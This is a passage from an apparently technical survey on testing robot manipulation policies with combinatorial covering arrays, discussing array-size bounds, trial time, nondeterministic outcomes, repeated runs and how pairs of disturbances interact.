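OpenVLA-OFT failed almost completely, as in *OGAM*, but π0.5 did somewhat better here. If π0.5 had an independent 13.2% chance of success on each of *OGAM*'s 24 feasible instructions, it would fail all of them only about 3% of the time. The tasks and scenes differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but this calculation is a reason not to treat zero out of 24 as proof that π0.5 can never follow a new instruction.

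The 24 rows also give less complete coverage than "pairwise" suggests. The covering array includes every pair of instruction parts in its 90 rows, but a pair that occurs only in infeasible rows is never tested on a feasible task. Li and colleagues avoid this by removing impossible tasks before they build the array. *OGAM* labelled feasibility after building the array and found that 62 of the 87 instructions were infeasible.

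Finding this failure did not require a covering array, since any one of the 24 feasible instructions would have exposed it in all four policies. The array's other rows helped show the range of substituted tasks and hazards, but *OGAM* does not compare the array with 87 randomly chosen instructions.

Fang and colleagues also tested a possible cause of failure that *OGAM* could not, because its scene never changed. They removed the object used in the trained task from the kitchen and gave the policies the same new instructions as before. Average success across the three policies doubled from 20% to 40%. π0.5 rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, and OpenVLA-OFT from 1.1% to 14.4%. The presence of the trained object would therefore make a good factor in a covering array. Tests with and without the object would probably produce a mix of successes and failures, which the tester could use to start working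 out which combinations matter.

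## How many trials are needed as factors and levels are added?

For the twelve kitchen factors, with four levels each, a covering array of strength two needs no more than 28 of the 16,777,216 possible rollouts. The same 28 rows can cover eight more factors. Adding levels or increasing the strength requires far more additional rows than adding factors does.

### The fewest rows possible

A covering array of strength t with v levels per factor has at least vᵗ rows, one for each combination of levels of any t factors. With four levels per factor, the minimum is 16 rows at strength two, 64 at strength three and 256 at strength four.

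The minimum number of rows rises as factors are added. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Östergård and Stevens, 2019) shows that covering all pairs of levels takes at least 19 rows for six four-level factors and 21 for seven. Deleting columns from a covering array leaves a covering array for the remaining factors, so the kitchen's twelve factors also need at least 21 rows.

An inequality from Colbourn extends this to higher strengths. In a strength-three array for the kitchen, the rows in which the robot has to move the mug must contain every pair of levels of the other eleven factors, because each such pair forms a triple with the mug. The same is true for the bowl, the pan and the sponge. The array therefore consists of four pairwise arrays of at least 21 rows each, or at least 84 rows in total. Each further increase in strength multiplies this minimum by the number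 of levels, so size grows exponentially with strength. Strength four takes at least 336 rows, and strength six, the top of the range that NIST recommends for critical software, takes at least 5,376.

### A table filled at random

These minimums do not show that a short array exists. *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays* (Sarkar and Colbourn, 2016) presents a standard proof that one does, which starts from a table filled at random.

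Suppose the tester picks each cell's level by rolling a four-sided die. A particular pair, such as dimmed light with ten extra objects, appears in any one row with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so N rows all miss it with probability (15/16)ᴺ. The twelve factors have 1,056 pairs, so a table misses 1,056 × (15/16)ᴺ of them on average. At 108 rows, this average is 0.99. A table can only miss a whole number of pairs, so an average below one means that at least one 108-row table misses none and is therefore a covering array.

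In general, an array with N rows exists once

C(k, t) · vᵗ · (1 − v⁻ᵗ)ᴺ < 1,

where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t of the k factors. Solving for N gives

N > ln(C(k, t) · vᵗ) / −ln(1 − v⁻ᵗ) ≈ vᵗ · ln(C(k, t) · vᵗ).

The kitchen has 220 × 64 = 14,080 three-way combinations and 495 × 256 = 126,720 four-way combinations, so the bound is 607 rows at strength three and 3,003 at strength four.

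The formula also shows why adding factors requires few extra rows. Each new random row covers, on average, one in sixteen of the pairs still missing, however many there are. Doubling the factors from 12 to 24 roughly quadruples the number of pairs, to 4,416, but raises the bound only from 108 rows to 131. Doubling again to 48 raises it to 152. Each doubling adds about the same number of rows, so the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of factors.

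NIST gives the same rule for the tables that its ACTS tool produces. It advises testers to keep each factor under about ten levels but considers hundreds of factors acceptable, and it has produced test sets for more than 2,000 factors. At a fixed strength, the number of trials grows as a power of the number of levels, not exponentially as NIST says. Doubling the levels from four to eight multiplies the vᵗ minimum by four at strength two and by 16 at strength four.

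Random rows become wasteful once few combinations are missing, so Sarkar and Colbourn stop early and add rows to cover the rest. After 65 random rows, the average number of missing pairs is 15.9, so some 65-row table misses at most 15. Adding one row for each missing pair gives a complete table of 80 rows. The same method gives 406 rows for triples and 1,841 for four-way combinations.

### Arrays that a tester can build

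The 28-row array comes from joining two small tables, a technique that Colbourn describes. The first table has 16 rows and five four-level columns, and any two of its columns contain every pair of levels exactly once. Copying each column four times makes 20 columns. Two columns copied from different originals still contain every pair, but two copies of the same column are identical, so they contain only the four pairs of equal levels.

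The second table supplies the twelve ordered pairs of different levels. It has twelve rows and four columns, and any two columns contain each pair once. Grömping (2026), in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, calls this an ordered design. The tester writes it under each group of four copies. The resulting array has 16 + 12 = 28 rows and 20 columns, and the kitchen test uses twelve of the columns.

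Published constructions for twelve four-level factors reach 121 rows at strength three and 508 at strength four.

| Twelve factors, four levels each | Strength 2 | Strength 3 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations to cover | 1,056 | 14,080 | 126,720 |
| vᵗ | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Lower bound from Colbourn's inequality and the 21-row minimum | 21 | 84 | 336 |
| Published construction | 28 | 121 | 508 |
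| Random table with repairs | 80 | 406 | 1,841 |
| Random table | 108 | 607 | 3,003 |

The random bounds are loose here, but they hold for any number of factors, and for very large arrays they can give fewer rows than the constructions. For 54 three-level factors at strength six, Sarkar and Colbourn's repaired table has 13,162 rows, while the smallest previously constructed array had 17,197.

Mathematicians know the exact minimum number of trials in few cases. The main one is covering every pair of levels when all factors have two levels, where N trials suffice for up to C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) factors. Six trials can therefore handle ten factors, and twelve can handle 462.

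For other cases, the usual reference was a set of tables that Colbourn maintained. They list the smallest known sizes, but not the arrays, for strengths two to six, up to 25 levels, and up to at least 10,000 factors. According to Grömping, the tables ended in 2025 after he retired and his university redesigned its website, though she keeps a copy from November 2024.

NIST offers downloadable covering arrays for factors with up to six levels. These are often longer than the best known arrays because NIST generated them with a general-purpose greedy program from the IPO family. NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists 4,295 rows for twelve six-level factors at strength four and 7,473 rows for thirty. Going from twelve to thirty factors gives 55 times as many four-way combinations but makes the array only 74% longer.

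### One factor with 100 levels

All of these arrays give every factor the same number of levels. When the numbers differ, an array needs at least as many rows as the product of the t largest level counts, and sometimes more. *Implementing arrays for fault detection in R software* (Grömping, 2024) gives an example with six factors that have 2, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 levels. There are 3,360 combinations, but 56 rows cover all the pairs. No smaller array could, because the two largest factors alone have 7 × 8 = 56 pairs of levels. The same 56 rows could include at least 600 two-level factors instead of two.

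The two largest factors can also make the array very long. If the kitchen's object factor had 100 objects instead of four, pairing each object with all four levels of every other factor would take 400 rows instead of 28. At strength three, each object would need its own pairwise array for the other eleven factors, so the total would be at least 100 × 21 = 2,100 rows. With 50 specific wordings as well as 100 objects, even a strength-two array would take 5,000 rows. The modest saving on instructions in *OGAM* was a mild form of this problem.

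The tester can shorten the table by replacing the object factor with a few properties, much as Wan and Wang could separate the kind of a disturbance from its strength. Five shapes, five materials and four sizes describe 100 objects, and the lower bound at strength two falls from 400 rows to 25. An array close to that size would include every pairing of shape and material but fewer than half of the 100 objects, so the trials may not reveal that a policy cannot grasp one particular mug.

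Wordings have no complete list, so a tester can keep the four types as levels and write a new sentence of the right type for each row. The array stays at 28 rows, with each type in seven of them, so it tests only a small sample of wordings. If one in ten sentences of some type makes the policy fail, all seven sentences will miss the problem with probability 0.9⁷, or 48%.

### Rules that exclude most combinations

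A few constraints hardly change the number of trials needed. In the nine-row example from *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, the constraint excludes only two of 36 combinations, and the minimum without it would also be nine rows.

Dense constraints remove the logarithmic growth. Suppose a tester keeps kitchens plausible by allowing at most two of the twelve factors to depart from their usual level in any rollout. Each factor has three unusual levels, so there are 66 × 9 = 594 pairs of unusual levels. Each row can contain only one of these pairs, so the array needs 594 rows instead of 28. Doubling the number of factors to 24 would raise this to 2,484 rows, about four times as many.

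The random-table argument fails here because it depends on choosing every column independently, which gives each pair a 1/16 chance of appearing in every row. Under the rule, a given pair of disturbances can appear only when all ten other factors are at their usual level. If the rule instead allowed four factors to depart from their usual levels, a row could contain six pairs of disturbances, and the minimum would fall to 99 rows. The physical rules in the GR00T study had a similar effect, which is why covering all pairs there took 224 of 773 configurations.

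### Covering some groups of factors more thoroughly

A tester who cannot run enough trials for strength three across all factors can use a variable-strength covering array. The tester lists the groups of factors that matter, and the array must contain every combination of levels within each group. *Upper bounds on the sizes of variable strength covering arrays* (2019) treats ordinary covering arrays as the special case in which the list contains every group of t factors. The mixed-strength array of 195 driving tests was a variable-strength array.

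In the kitchen, a tester might suspect that six factors act together: camera distance, camera angle, brightness, the object's position, the extra objects and the object's name. Covering every triple among those six, and every pair among all twelve, takes 64 rows, about half the 121 rows that cover every triple among all twelve. Fewer than 64 rows would not be enough, because any three four-level factors have 64 combinations.

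The construction starts from an orthogonal array in Grömping's 2026 report that has 64 rows and 21 four-level columns. Three of the columns run through all 64 combinations of their levels, and each of the others is a fixed function of these three. Any two columns contain every pair of levels, and any three contain every triple unless one of them can be computed from the other two. The tester can assign the six suspected factors to six columns among which no three have this dependence, and the other factors to any six of the remaining columns.

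Variable strength also helps with the 100 objects. Grömping (2024) suggests lower strength for the few factors that have many levels and high strength for the rest. If each object needs to appear only once, while the other eleven factors still cover all their pairs, 100 rows are enough instead of 400. Each object then appears with only one counter surface and one brightness level, so the array could easily miss that the policy loses sight of a pan against the patterned surface.

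The tester chooses the groups by judgement, and a wrong guess leaves the important triple uncovered. Partial covering arrays avoid the guess by covering only a set proportion of the groups of t factors, without specifying which. They can be much shorter than full ones because the last few combinations take the most rows to cover. On average, 191 random rows contain 95% of the kitchen's triples, whereas the random-table bound for covering all of them is 607 rows.

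### From rows to hours

On a real robot, every row takes a person's time. *R2S-Eval* (2026), which compares six policies, found that operator time for running, resetting, monitoring and scoring grew roughly in proportion to the number of trials. A tester can therefore estimate the total operator time by multiplying the number of rows by the time per trial.

*RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark that tests policies in simulation and on real robots, reports a fast rate for real trials. Its standardised setup ran 180 trials of π0.5 in 202 minutes, including resets, or about 67 seconds per trial. But it ran each task's ten trials as a block, while a covering array changes most factors from one row to the next. The last column below therefore adds an assumed five minutes per row for rearranging the kitchen, and a laboratory should replace this figure with its own measurement.

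| Kitchen design | Rows | Hours at 67 seconds per row | Hours with five more minutes per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| All pairs, and triples of six factors | 64 | 1.2 | 6.5 |
| All triples | 121 | 2.3 | 12.3 |
| All pairs, with 100 objects | 400 | 7.5 | 40.8 |
| All four-way combinations | 508 | 9.5 | 51.8 |
| All six-way combinations, at the minimum | 5,376 | 101 | 549 |

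At 67 seconds each, all 16,777,216 combinations would take about 36 years of continuous running. The figures are for one trial per row, so running each row ten times would multiply them by ten.

Rearranging the scene between trials may take more effort than running the robot. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), which tests policies on several low-cost arms in parallel, describes scene reset as the main manual step. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) mentions methods that consider the effort of switching when choosing which factors to change. A tester using a covering array can reorder the rows to reduce this effort, since the order does not affect which combinations they contain.

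Running the 28 rows in random order would require about 21 changes of counter surface, while sorting them by surface requires only three. But sorting mixes the effect of the surface with that of anything else that drifts during the day, such as daylight or a loosening gripper, so the tester may blame the wrong one. Some cells in an array can take any level without losing coverage, and the tester can fill these with the previous row's level to avoid another change.

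*AutoEval* (2025) replaces most of the operator's work with a program that judges success and a learned policy that resets the scene after each trial. Training the reset policy takes about 100 demonstrations, typically less than two hours of work. The policy returns the scene to one of the task's normal starting states, whereas each row of a covering array specifies a particular starting state. An operator would still have to change the counter surface and move the camera.

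Running several robot arms in parallel shortens the calendar time but introduces differences between the arms, which the factor list doesn't include. If there are four arms, the tester can make the arm a thirteenth factor. This adds no rows because the 28-row array has eight spare columns.

Simulation needs no manual resets. *OGAM* limits each test rollout to 20 seconds. If rollouts last that long and the simulator runs at the speed of a real robot, the 508 rows for four-way combinations take under three hours on one copy of the simulator. All 16.8 million combinations would take about four days on 1,000 copies. Exhaustive simulation is possible for one task and twelve factors, but it takes a lot of compute. Two more four-level factors would extend the run on 1,000 copies to two months.

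Simulated results do not establish how the real robot behaves. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation* describes gaps in appearance and physics between simulation and reality, and treats real trials as the gold standard. A tester with a single day on the robot could run the 508 rows in simulation first, then run the 28 pairwise rows on the robot in the real kitchen and use the remaining hours there to repeat the rows that failed in simulation.

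## What does a pass mean when the same trial can end differently?

Testers developed covering arrays for systems that give the same result each time. JMP's *Overview of Covering Arrays* (2026), part of the manual for a statistics program, describes a test run as typically deterministic and calls replicate runs wasteful. In line with that advice, every row count so far assumes one rollout per row. But a robot can put the mug in the sink on one attempt and drop it on the next, even when the kitchen looks the same.

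### Why the same kitchen gives different results

Part of the variation comes from the policy. Many recent VLAs, including π0.5, generate each chunk of actions from random noise, so two rollouts that start identically soon differ. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, ran π0.5 three times from each of several hundred simulated starting scenes in four tasks. The three runs disagreed on success or failure in 39% to 60% of the scenes, depending on the task. When they also fixed the random noise, the runs agreed in all 100 scenes they checked, so the policy's sampling caused all of the disagreement in that simulator.

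*Retriever* (2026) describes a policy that samples its actions as if it were a deterministic policy with the noise as an extra input. Fixing that noise lets a tester replay a failure exactly. But the noise makes a poor factor, because it has no meaningful levels and the robot draws new noise every time somebody uses it. A pass with fixed noise shows only that the policy succeeded with that draw.

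Simulated physics can also vary with the type of processor. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran the same policy with the same seed and starting state on two types of processor. In one LIBERO task, the simulator's internal state differed very slightly between the two runs from the first step onward. The difference grew mainly where the bowl touched the table, and it reached the camera images at step 54, the robot's actions at step 58 and the success check at step 88. Repeats on the same machine were identical.

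Simulators that run many scenes in parallel on a graphics processor can also make the same trial end differently. *GPUSimBench* (2026) found that parallel copies of the same scene diverged in two of them, Isaac Lab and ManiSkill. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026), rerunning an unchanged policy with the same seeds changed the outcome in 28% to 58% of episodes. Nondeterministic graphics processing is one suspected cause. A tester should therefore check whether the simulator gives the same result on a rerun before treating a row's simulated result as final.

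On a real robot, the camera never records exactly the same image twice, the light changes, and a person puts the objects back by hand. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, tested policies that put a green ball in a basket. He ran twelve pairs of blocks, and both blocks in a pair used the same trained policy and the same ten ball placements. The outcome differed between the two blocks for 40 of the 120 placements. If placement had made no difference, he would have expected 44 to differ. Scoring also adds variation, since recordings contradicted his score sheet in 2% of 1,340 episodes.

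Some failures do repeat. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran a policy 16 times in each of 720 simulated kitchen scenes. It succeeded in 64.3% of the scenes on the first run and in 77.4% at least once in 16 runs. It therefore failed every time in more than a fifth of the scenes, while in others the result varied between runs. If every scene had offered the same 64.3% chance of success, almost none would have had 16 failures.

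### How many runs a combination needs

Suppose a triggering combination makes the policy fail with probability p. The chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see at least one failure with 95% confidence, the tester needs (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

If a trial fails with probability p on each independent run, it takes 5 runs at p = 0.5, 14 at p = 0.2 and 29 at p = 0.1 to have at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. With 95% confidence, a single successful run rules out only failure probabilities above 95%, and ten successes in ten runs rule out those above 26%.

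The simplest way to get the extra runs is to repeat the whole 28-row array for the kitchen. The 64-row orthogonal array from the previous section takes fewer runs than four copies of that array, because it contains every pair exactly four times. The totals in the fourth column use the orthogonal array as often as possible and add copies of the 28-row array to make up the rest. The last column assumes 67 seconds for the rollout and five minutes for rearranging the kitchen.

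| Failure probability | Runs of each pair | Rollouts, repeating the 28 rows | Rollouts, using the 64-row array | Hours for the shorter design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 140 | 92 | 9.4 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 392 | 248 | 25.3 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 812 | 476 | 48.5 |

Mathematicians call the guaranteed number of appearances the index of the array, λ. *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* (Calbert and Dougherty, 2022) recommends a higher index for systems that can give different results on the same test. An array needs at least λvᵗ rows, or 80 for five appearances of each pair in the kitchen, so 92 rows is close to the minimum. For large arrays, repetition adds far fewer rows in proportion to the total. With 2,000 seven-level factors at strength six, the paper's upper bound rises from about 6.0 million rows to 9.1 million when every combination has to appear ten times instead of once.

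### When rows may be pooled

In an array with N rows and v levels per factor, each pair appears in N/v² rows on average, with the other factors changed each time. For the 28-row kitchen array, the average is 1.75, but some pairs appear four times and at least 41% appear only once, whichever twelve columns the tester uses. Dougherty, Green and Kim (2023), in *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, count similar proportions in a seven-row array for 15 two-level factors, where 39% of the pairs appear once, 46% twice and 14% three times.

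Rows that share a pair can be treated as repeat runs of that pair if the other factors don't change the probability of failure. Suppose dim light with ten extra objects appears in four rows and makes the policy fail half the time. The chance that all four succeed is 0.5⁴, or 6%. But if the failure also requires the camera to be twice as far away as usual, and only one of the four rows has that camera distance, the chance that all four succeed is 50%. Pooling rows therefore relies again on the assumption that nothing masks the failure. Repeating one row avoids that assumption but tests the pair with only one combination of the other factors.

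Pooled rows must also be independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a set of simulated factory tasks, lets each job start from whatever state the previous one left behind. According to its documentation, counting such jobs as separate observations understates the uncertainty. The same applies if nobody resets a kitchen between rows. Results can also vary between sessions. Sheng and colleagues ran identical code on the same scenes in eleven separate sessions, and the success rate ranged over 14.5 percentage points, while chance alone would have given a range of about nine. Running each repeat of the array in a separate session, in a new order, keeps a period of poor performance from affecting only one group of rows.

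What counts as a repeat also depends on the claim. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that evidence for claims about unseen objects should be counted in objects, not rollouts. Fourteen successes with the same mug therefore count as one object when the claim is about mugs in general.

### Policies that also fail in an ordinary kitchen

Conversely, a row can fail even though no combination caused the failure. If a policy succeeds 70% of the time whatever the conditions, about eight of the 28 rows will fail, and the chance that all 28 succeed is about one in 20,000. Even a policy with a 95% success rate would pass the whole array only 24% of the time. The elimination method used on rollout B in the three-factor kitchen is then unreliable, because a failing row may contain no trigger and a passing row may contain one.

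Testers of other models often count a failure only if the undisturbed input succeeds, as *M3-Test* does. This filter is not enough for a robot. Sheng and colleagues reran, unchanged, the scenes in which π0.5 had succeeded, and 28% to 42% of them failed, depending on the task. A tester who applied a harmless disturbance to those scenes would have blamed it for failures in about a third of them. A plain rerun of the same scenes gives the baseline. Some rows also fail by chance. On one task, 43% of the failures succeeded on a plain rerun, so a tester who repeats only the failing rows should estimate their failure rate from the new runs alone.

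When failures happen by chance, the tester has to compare success rates instead of looking for a single fault, which takes many more rollouts. According to *RoboLab* (2026), when the true success rate is 50%, ten trials leave an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way, and 100 trials leave about 10. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, it takes 57 matched pairs of trials to establish a 20-point difference between two policies. In the 28-row array, each level of a factor appears in seven rows, far too few to compare dim light with normal light. In the 476-rollout design, each level appears 119 times and each pair of levels at least 29 times, so the tester can estimate the effect of a level to within about 9 points and the effect of a pair to within about 18.

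### Regression on the results

Regression uses all the rows at once to estimate each factor's effect. For successes and failures, the usual form is logistic regression, which works with the odds, meaning the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. With a brightness effect, a clutter effect and an interaction between them, the model is

ln(odds) = b₀ + b₁·dim + b₂·clutter + b₃·dim·clutter,

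where "dim" and "clutter" are 1 if the condition is present and 0 if not. If b₃ is clearly below zero, the two disturbances together do more harm than their separate effects predict.

An array needs at least as many different rows as there are quantities to estimate. Twelve four-level factors have 36 separate effects, since each has three levels to compare with the usual one, and the baseline b₀ brings the total to 37 quantities. The 28-row array has too few rows to estimate these, but the 64-row array has enough. Including all the interactions between pairs of factors adds another 594 effects, so the tester would need at least 631 different rows, and many more for useful precision. In practice, the tester has to assume that only a few interactions matter. The balance of the 64-row orthogonal array also keeps a brightness effect from getting mixed up with a clutter effect.

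Whether two factors interact can depend on the scale. Suppose the policy succeeds 90% of the time in the usual kitchen and 80% under either disturbance alone. The corrected product rule described earlier predicts 0.9 × (0.8/0.9)² = 71% for both together. The logistic model without an interaction multiplies odds, giving 9 × (4/9)² = 1.78, which is a success rate of 64%. If the measured rate is 68%, the combination is worse than the product rule predicts but better than the logistic model predicts. A tester who reports an interaction therefore has to say which rule they compared the result with.

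Repeated runs of a row also share everything particular to that row. Cowling handled a similar problem by treating each block of ten episodes as a cluster, so the regression did not count the ten as fully independent. A tester could likewise cluster runs by row or session.

### Arrays that identify the combination

Covering arrays show whether any combination matters, but Seidel, Sarkar and colleagues note in *Separating interaction effects using locating and detecting arrays* that the arrays do not in general identify which one. *Coverage, Location, Detection, and Measurement*, the abstract of a Fields Institute mathematics talk, also separates these two questions.

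A locating array adds a condition. If ρ(T) is the set of rows that contain a combination T, a covering array requires every ρ(T) to have at least one row. A locating array for a single trigger also requires ρ(T) to be different for every T, so that the set of failing rows points to one combination. The three-factor kitchen shows how this works. Take all eight possible rollouts except 000 and 111, where the digits again stand for lighting, distractor and wording. If one pair of levels causes failure every time, these rollouts fail:

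| Two factors | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting, distractor | 001 | 010, 011 | 100, 101 | 110 |
| Lighting, wording | 010 | 001, 011 | 100, 110 | 101 |
| Distractor, wording | 100 | 001, 101 | 010, 110 | 011 |

No two cells are the same, so six rollouts are enough to identify the pair of factor values that causes the failure. If rollouts 010 and 110 fail, the cause is the combination of a distractor and the original wording.

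Suppose that pair causes failure only half the time. With probability 1/4 both rollouts fail, and the tester identifies the pair correctly. With probability 1/4 neither fails. With probability 1/2 only one fails, and the tester blames a harmless pair, either normal light with the original wording or dim light with a distractor. Dougherty and colleagues therefore require a separation, meaning that the row sets of any two combinations must differ in at least a chosen number of rows. Running each of the six rollouts five times raises to 94% the chance that 010 and 110 each fail at least once, provided the policy never fails for other reasons.

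A detecting array makes the analysis simpler. Every harmless combination appears in at least one row without the trigger, so the tester can cross off every combination that occurs in a successful row and keep what remains. For the three-factor kitchen, all eight rollouts form a detecting array for one triggering pair. This elimination is especially unreliable with a robot, since one lucky success in a row that contains the trigger crosses off the trigger itself.

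*Constrained Locating Arrays and Constrained Detecting Arrays* (Jin, 2022) extends both designs to factors with constraints, which tests in a kitchen would need. Allowing for several triggers is harder. For 20 three-level factors there are 1,710 pairs of levels, and Dougherty and colleagues calculate that checking an array for up to two triggers requires comparing more than a trillion pairs of candidate sets. Most existing methods assume a single trigger. A policy like GR00T, which failed 22 of 25 configurations, is far from meeting that assumption, and regression or a simple comparison of success rates would suit it better.

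### What a fully passed array supports

*Fault Location and Resolvable Set Systems* (Colbourn, Fan and Horsley) treats a clean result from deterministic tests as a certificate that no combination of at most t levels causes a fault. A robot can pass a trial once and fail it the next time, so the claim has to include the number of runs. If all 476 rollouts in the longest design succeed, the tester can say that each pair of the listed levels, against the backgrounds tested, probably causes failure less than 10% of the time. If each of the 28 rows is run only once and all succeed, the claim for a pair that appears in one row weakens to less than 95% of the time.

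The claim is also limited to the values the tester used. CALVIN's standard test puts its blocks in the same positions every time. When Jiang and colleagues drew new positions from the range used in training, one policy went from completing an average of 4.17 out of five tasks in a row to 3.14. A team that keeps improving a policy against the same 28 kitchens could run into the same problem. Drawing a new value within each level for every repeat makes this less likely.

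As with the four-row table, none of this measures the failure rate in use, which is what an engineer means by reliability. On average, a row of the 28-row array has nine of the twelve factors away from their usual level. If each factor in a real home were at its usual level 95% of the time, independently of the others, more than half of all attempts would have all twelve at their usual level, a combination that appears in at most one row of the array. A policy that drops the mug in one of every ten such attempts could easily succeed in that row. Another policy might fail half the rows and still do well in most homes.

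To estimate the failure rate in use, the tester needs rollouts drawn from the conditions the robot will meet, in their usual proportions. By the same formula for n, it takes 59 rollouts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. The tester could instead weight the success rates from a regression by how often each condition occurs, if somebody has recorded those frequencies.

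## Do robot policies fail because of a few factors acting together?

Every row count in the last two sections depends on the strength of the array, and the right strength depends on how many factors it takes to make a policy fail. Software testers can look this up in records of past failures, but robot policies have no such records. The closest substitute is a few experiments, mostly in simulation, that applied several disturbances at once. They mainly report success rates, which are weaker evidence than they may seem about which combinations of factors cause failures.

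### Two meanings of interaction

In combinatorial testing, two factors interact when a failure in a single case needs both of them. For example, a policy might succeed in a kitchen with dim light and in the same kitchen with a distractor, but fail there when both are present. In statistics, two factors interact when the average success rate over many cases with both factors differs from the rate expected from their separate effects.

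Suppose a policy always gives the same result in the same kitchen, and succeeds in all of 100 undisturbed kitchens. Dim light makes it fail in 20 of them, and a distractor makes it fail in 20. Suppose also that no kitchen needs both disturbances to fail, and that neither disturbance cancels the effect of the other. The number of successes under both then depends only on how far the two groups of 20 overlap:

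| The two groups of failing kitchens | Successes under both disturbances | Prediction rule that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Are the same 20 kitchens | 80 | harder factor alone |
| Share 4 kitchens, as chance would predict | 64 | multiplying the rates |
| Share no kitchens | 60 | adding the losses |

A tester who expects the success rates to multiply would report a harmful interaction at 60 successes and a favourable one at 80, although no failure in these kitchens requires both disturbances. The tester could also miss a real interaction. If the same 20 kitchens fail under either disturbance and another 16 fail only under both, the policy succeeds in 64 kitchens, exactly as the multiplication rule predicts, and the tester would miss 16 triggering pairs.

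The rates alone show an interaction only when fewer than 60 or more than 80 kitchens succeed under both disturbances together. With fewer than 60, some kitchens must succeed under each disturbance alone but fail under the two together. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) calls this an emergent failure. With more than 80, some kitchens must fail under one disturbance alone but succeed under the two together, which the paper calls a compensated success. For any success rates a and b under the individual disturbances, the limits are a + b − 1 and the smaller of a and b.

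### Do pairs of disturbances compound?

In 2023, Xie and colleagues applied the "harder factor alone" rule to pairs of changes in Factor World, their set of simulated tasks, and on a real robot. They concluded that most pairs do not compound, and that researchers can therefore study the factors one at a time.

The real robot had to pick up one of six objects from a counter. It succeeded in 91.7% of trials without changes, 88.9% with a new background, 80.6% with new distractors and 52.8% with a new table texture. The table compares two pairs of changes with the three prediction rules, accounting for the robot's failures in trials without changes.

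| Changes | Measured success | Harder factor alone | Multiplying the rates | Adding the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table texture and background | 55.6% | 52.8% | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| Table texture and distractors | 50.0% | 52.8% | 46.4% | 41.7% |

The rule that uses only the harder factor comes closest for both pairs, but the robot experiment is too small to choose between the rules. Xie and colleagues ran 12 trials on each of three new table textures. A success rate from 36 trials is uncertain by about 16 percentage points either way, which is more than any difference listed in the table.

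The simulated experiment is larger. It covered all 21 pairs of seven factors, in three tasks and with five separately trained policies per task. Xie and colleagues calculated

(P_AB − min(P_A, P_B)) / min(P_A, P_B),

where P_A and P_B are the success rates under each change alone and P_AB is the rate under both. The result lay between −6% and 6% for 16 of the 21 pairs.

This is a lenient test of compounding. If the easier factor removes only 5% of the successes, two independent factors also fall within the band, because the product of their success rates is 5% below the harder factor's rate alone. Many of the changes may have been this mild, since training in more varied environments cut the largest single-factor loss from 40 percentage points to under 10.

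In two of the other five pairs, the policy did better under both changes than under the harder one alone: new object textures with new distractors, and new lighting with new distractors. Unless chance explains the difference, some cases that failed under one change must have succeeded under both, so even this older study contains a sign of compensated successes.

Fei and colleagues found much larger losses when they tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of LIBERO-Plus disturbances, with 2,000 trials per condition. They left out reworded instructions because the policy seemed to ignore its instructions. Its success rate was 97.1% without disturbances. Each of the six disturbances alone reduced it, to 82.1% for lighting, 71.8% for object layout, 71.5% for sensor noise, 57.3% for camera, 39.1% for the arm's starting position and 85.8% for the remaining disturbance.

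| Pair | Measured success | Multiplying the rates | Adding the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background, lighting | 67.1% | 72.5% | 70.8% |
| Layout, lighting | 57.2% | 60.7% | 56.8% |
| Layout, background | 57.0% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Lighting, noise | 54.0% | 60.5% | 56.5% |
| Background, noise | 51.1% | 63.1% | 60.2% |
| Layout, noise | 44.6% | 52.8% | 46.2% |
| Lighting, camera | 39.7% | 48.4% | 42.3% |
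| Background, camera | 37.7% | 50.6% | 46.0% |
| Camera, noise | 36.7% | 42.2% | 31.7% |
| Layout, camera | 36.0% | 42.3% | 32.0% |
| Background, starting position | 30.0% | 34.5% | 27.8% |
| Lighting, starting position | 29.7% | 33.1% | 24.1% |
| Layout, starting position | 24.4% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Noise, starting position | 22.2% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Camera, starting position | 19.1% | 23.1% | 0% |

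Every pair did worse than the multiplication rule predicts, by 3 to 13 percentage points. By Xie and colleagues' measure, every pair also did 18% to 51% worse than the harder factor alone, so none would have fallen within their 6% band. The two studies used different policies and disturbance strengths, and either difference could explain the gap.

Fei and colleagues concluded that disturbances interact and that robustness to several cannot be worked out from robustness to each. Their test for this uses the four success rates under neither disturbance, each one alone and both: s₀₀, s₁₀, s₀₁ and s₁₁. They divide each by the sum of all four to get p₀₀, p₁₀, p₀₁ and p₁₁, and then calculate the gap

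Δ = p₁₁ − (p₁₀ + p₁₁)(p₀₁ + p₁₁) = p₁₁p₀₀ − p₁₀p₀₁.

The gap is negative exactly when s₁₁ is less than s₁₀s₀₁/s₀₀, so this is the multiplication rule in another form. The gap was negative for all 15 pairs and statistically significant at the 5% level for 12 of them.

Eight of the 15 pairs did better than predicted by adding the losses from each factor. For example, 19.1% of trials succeed when the camera and the starting position change together, which is 19 points above that prediction but 4 points below the other rule's. The direction of the interaction therefore depends on which rule is used.

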